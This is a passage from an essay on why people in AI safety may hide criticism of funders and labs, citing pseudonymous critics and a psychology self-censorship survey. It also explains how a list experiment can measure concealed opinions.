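The staff member who had investigated the grant replied that he had checked references, weighed similar concerns and made a bet with a low chance of a large payoff. Some participants found this inadequate, and one called it "very close to content-free". While they argued, another participant received a private message from someone who didn't feel comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy in public. The sender asked whether a foundation that no longer considered openness very important should still call itself "Open". The participant posted the exchange with the sender's permission. The thread already contained harsher remarks, so at least some people could have asked the question publicly. The sender may have had more to lose than the others, or may have been more timid.

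The same year, two main authors calling themselves Omega began a series of evaluations of large AI safety labs. One was a technical researcher with more than four years in the field. The two would have preferred to sign their names, but believed it would not be "a wise move, professionally speaking". They could have been worried about funders, future employers or colleagues. One of their first targets was Conjecture, a London company funded mainly by venture capitalists. A philanthropic funder had little reason to resent criticism of it, so in that case they probably had more to fear from people in the field.

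Omega also said that much of the criticism they knew of took place in private conversations that junior people seldom heard. They were talking about research labs, not foundations. If people keep criticism of labs private too, ordinary professional caution probably explains some of the difference between what they say about funders in private and in public.

Their pseudonym protected their careers, but one of them still took the hostile comments hard, and suspected that readers would have phrased things differently to a named person. They also struggled to find technical contributors, because few people want to do unpaid, anonymous work that may attract a lot of pushback. They often couldn't say that they had witnessed something themselves without revealing who they were. Even a critic with a safe pseudonym has reasons not to post, so anonymous posts are a poor measure of how much criticism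 people hold back.

A later post, *against anonymous hit pieces*, objected to the pseudonym. It argued that people accused of bad research or bad character should be able to judge their accusers' motives, and proposed that a small panel of trusted people vet anonymous critics. The writer had created a throwaway account to post it, and a commenter inferred from this that people must be more afraid of speaking up than expected. If the writer was afraid, it was unlikely to be of a funder, because the post defended established labs. Fear of other forum users is more plausible, and some people just prefer not to use their names.

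### Measuring what people conceal

These cases show that some people hold back criticism, but not what proportion do. A confidential survey could estimate that proportion if respondents trusted it. A *list experiment* is designed for people who wouldn't trust such a survey, because no individual has to reveal their answer to the sensitive question.

The researcher randomly divides the respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at an AI company" and "I would move abroad for a job". The second group sees the same four and a fifth, sensitive one, perhaps "I think my main funder does the field more harm than good". Each person reports how many of the statements are true of them, without saying which. Suppose the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.3 must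 come from the fifth statement, and about 30 per cent of the respondents hold that view.

The researcher then asks the first group about the funder directly, and 12 per cent admit to the view. The difference of 18 percentage points is the share of all respondents who conceal it. As a proportion of those who hold the view, it is

1 − 12/30 = 60 per cent.

This is probably a low estimate of *s*, the share of dissenters who keep quiet, because admitting something in a survey takes less courage than posting it under one's own name.

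Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so the list should include something that hardly anybody would claim. The method also works only if seeing the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others. The results are very noisy, because answers to the harmless statements vary too. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 18-point estimate would be about 21 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. With 800 in each group it would be about 10 points, but a few foundations may not have 1,600 willing grantees between them.

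A list experiment also hides each person's answer from funders, colleagues and the researcher, so by itself it can't show whom people were hiding from. The fifth statement could include the motive, for example "I have withheld criticism of a funder because I feared losing money". That would measure funder-induced silence directly, provided people know why they kept quiet.

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on what AI safety researchers think of their funders, but a more conventional survey of another profession is a useful model. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and used the interviews to write a questionnaire. The questionnaire, which 470 professors completed, covered ten conclusions that many people in the field treat as taboo. For each conclusion, some professors were completely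 certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false.

Clark and colleagues measured opinions and self-censorship in the same people, so they could see which side self-censored more. Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported censoring themselves more. Suppose 50 professors in a department accept such a conclusion and 50 reject it, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second keep quiet. Students will hear 25 professors defend the conclusion and 45 attack it, and think that only about a third of the department accepts it. The apparent consensus about a funder could be distorted in the same way if its critics are quieter than its supporters.

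According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds* (2024), the professors feared abuse, ostracism, disciplinary action and dismissal. They did not report fear of a philanthropist. People in AI safety could have most of these fears too, so a survey of them would need to ask about each one separately. The psychologists were also asked directly whether they censored themselves, and the most frightened may have denied it.

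Most of the professors admitted to some self-censorship. But a psychologist writing in The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter points out that most of them also supported research on the taboo subjects and felt contempt for colleagues who tried to suppress science for political reasons. Many therefore kept quiet among colleagues who would mostly have defended their right to speak. Their caution could still be reasonable, because a small hostile minority can do a lot of damage to a career, especially if it includes the head of department.
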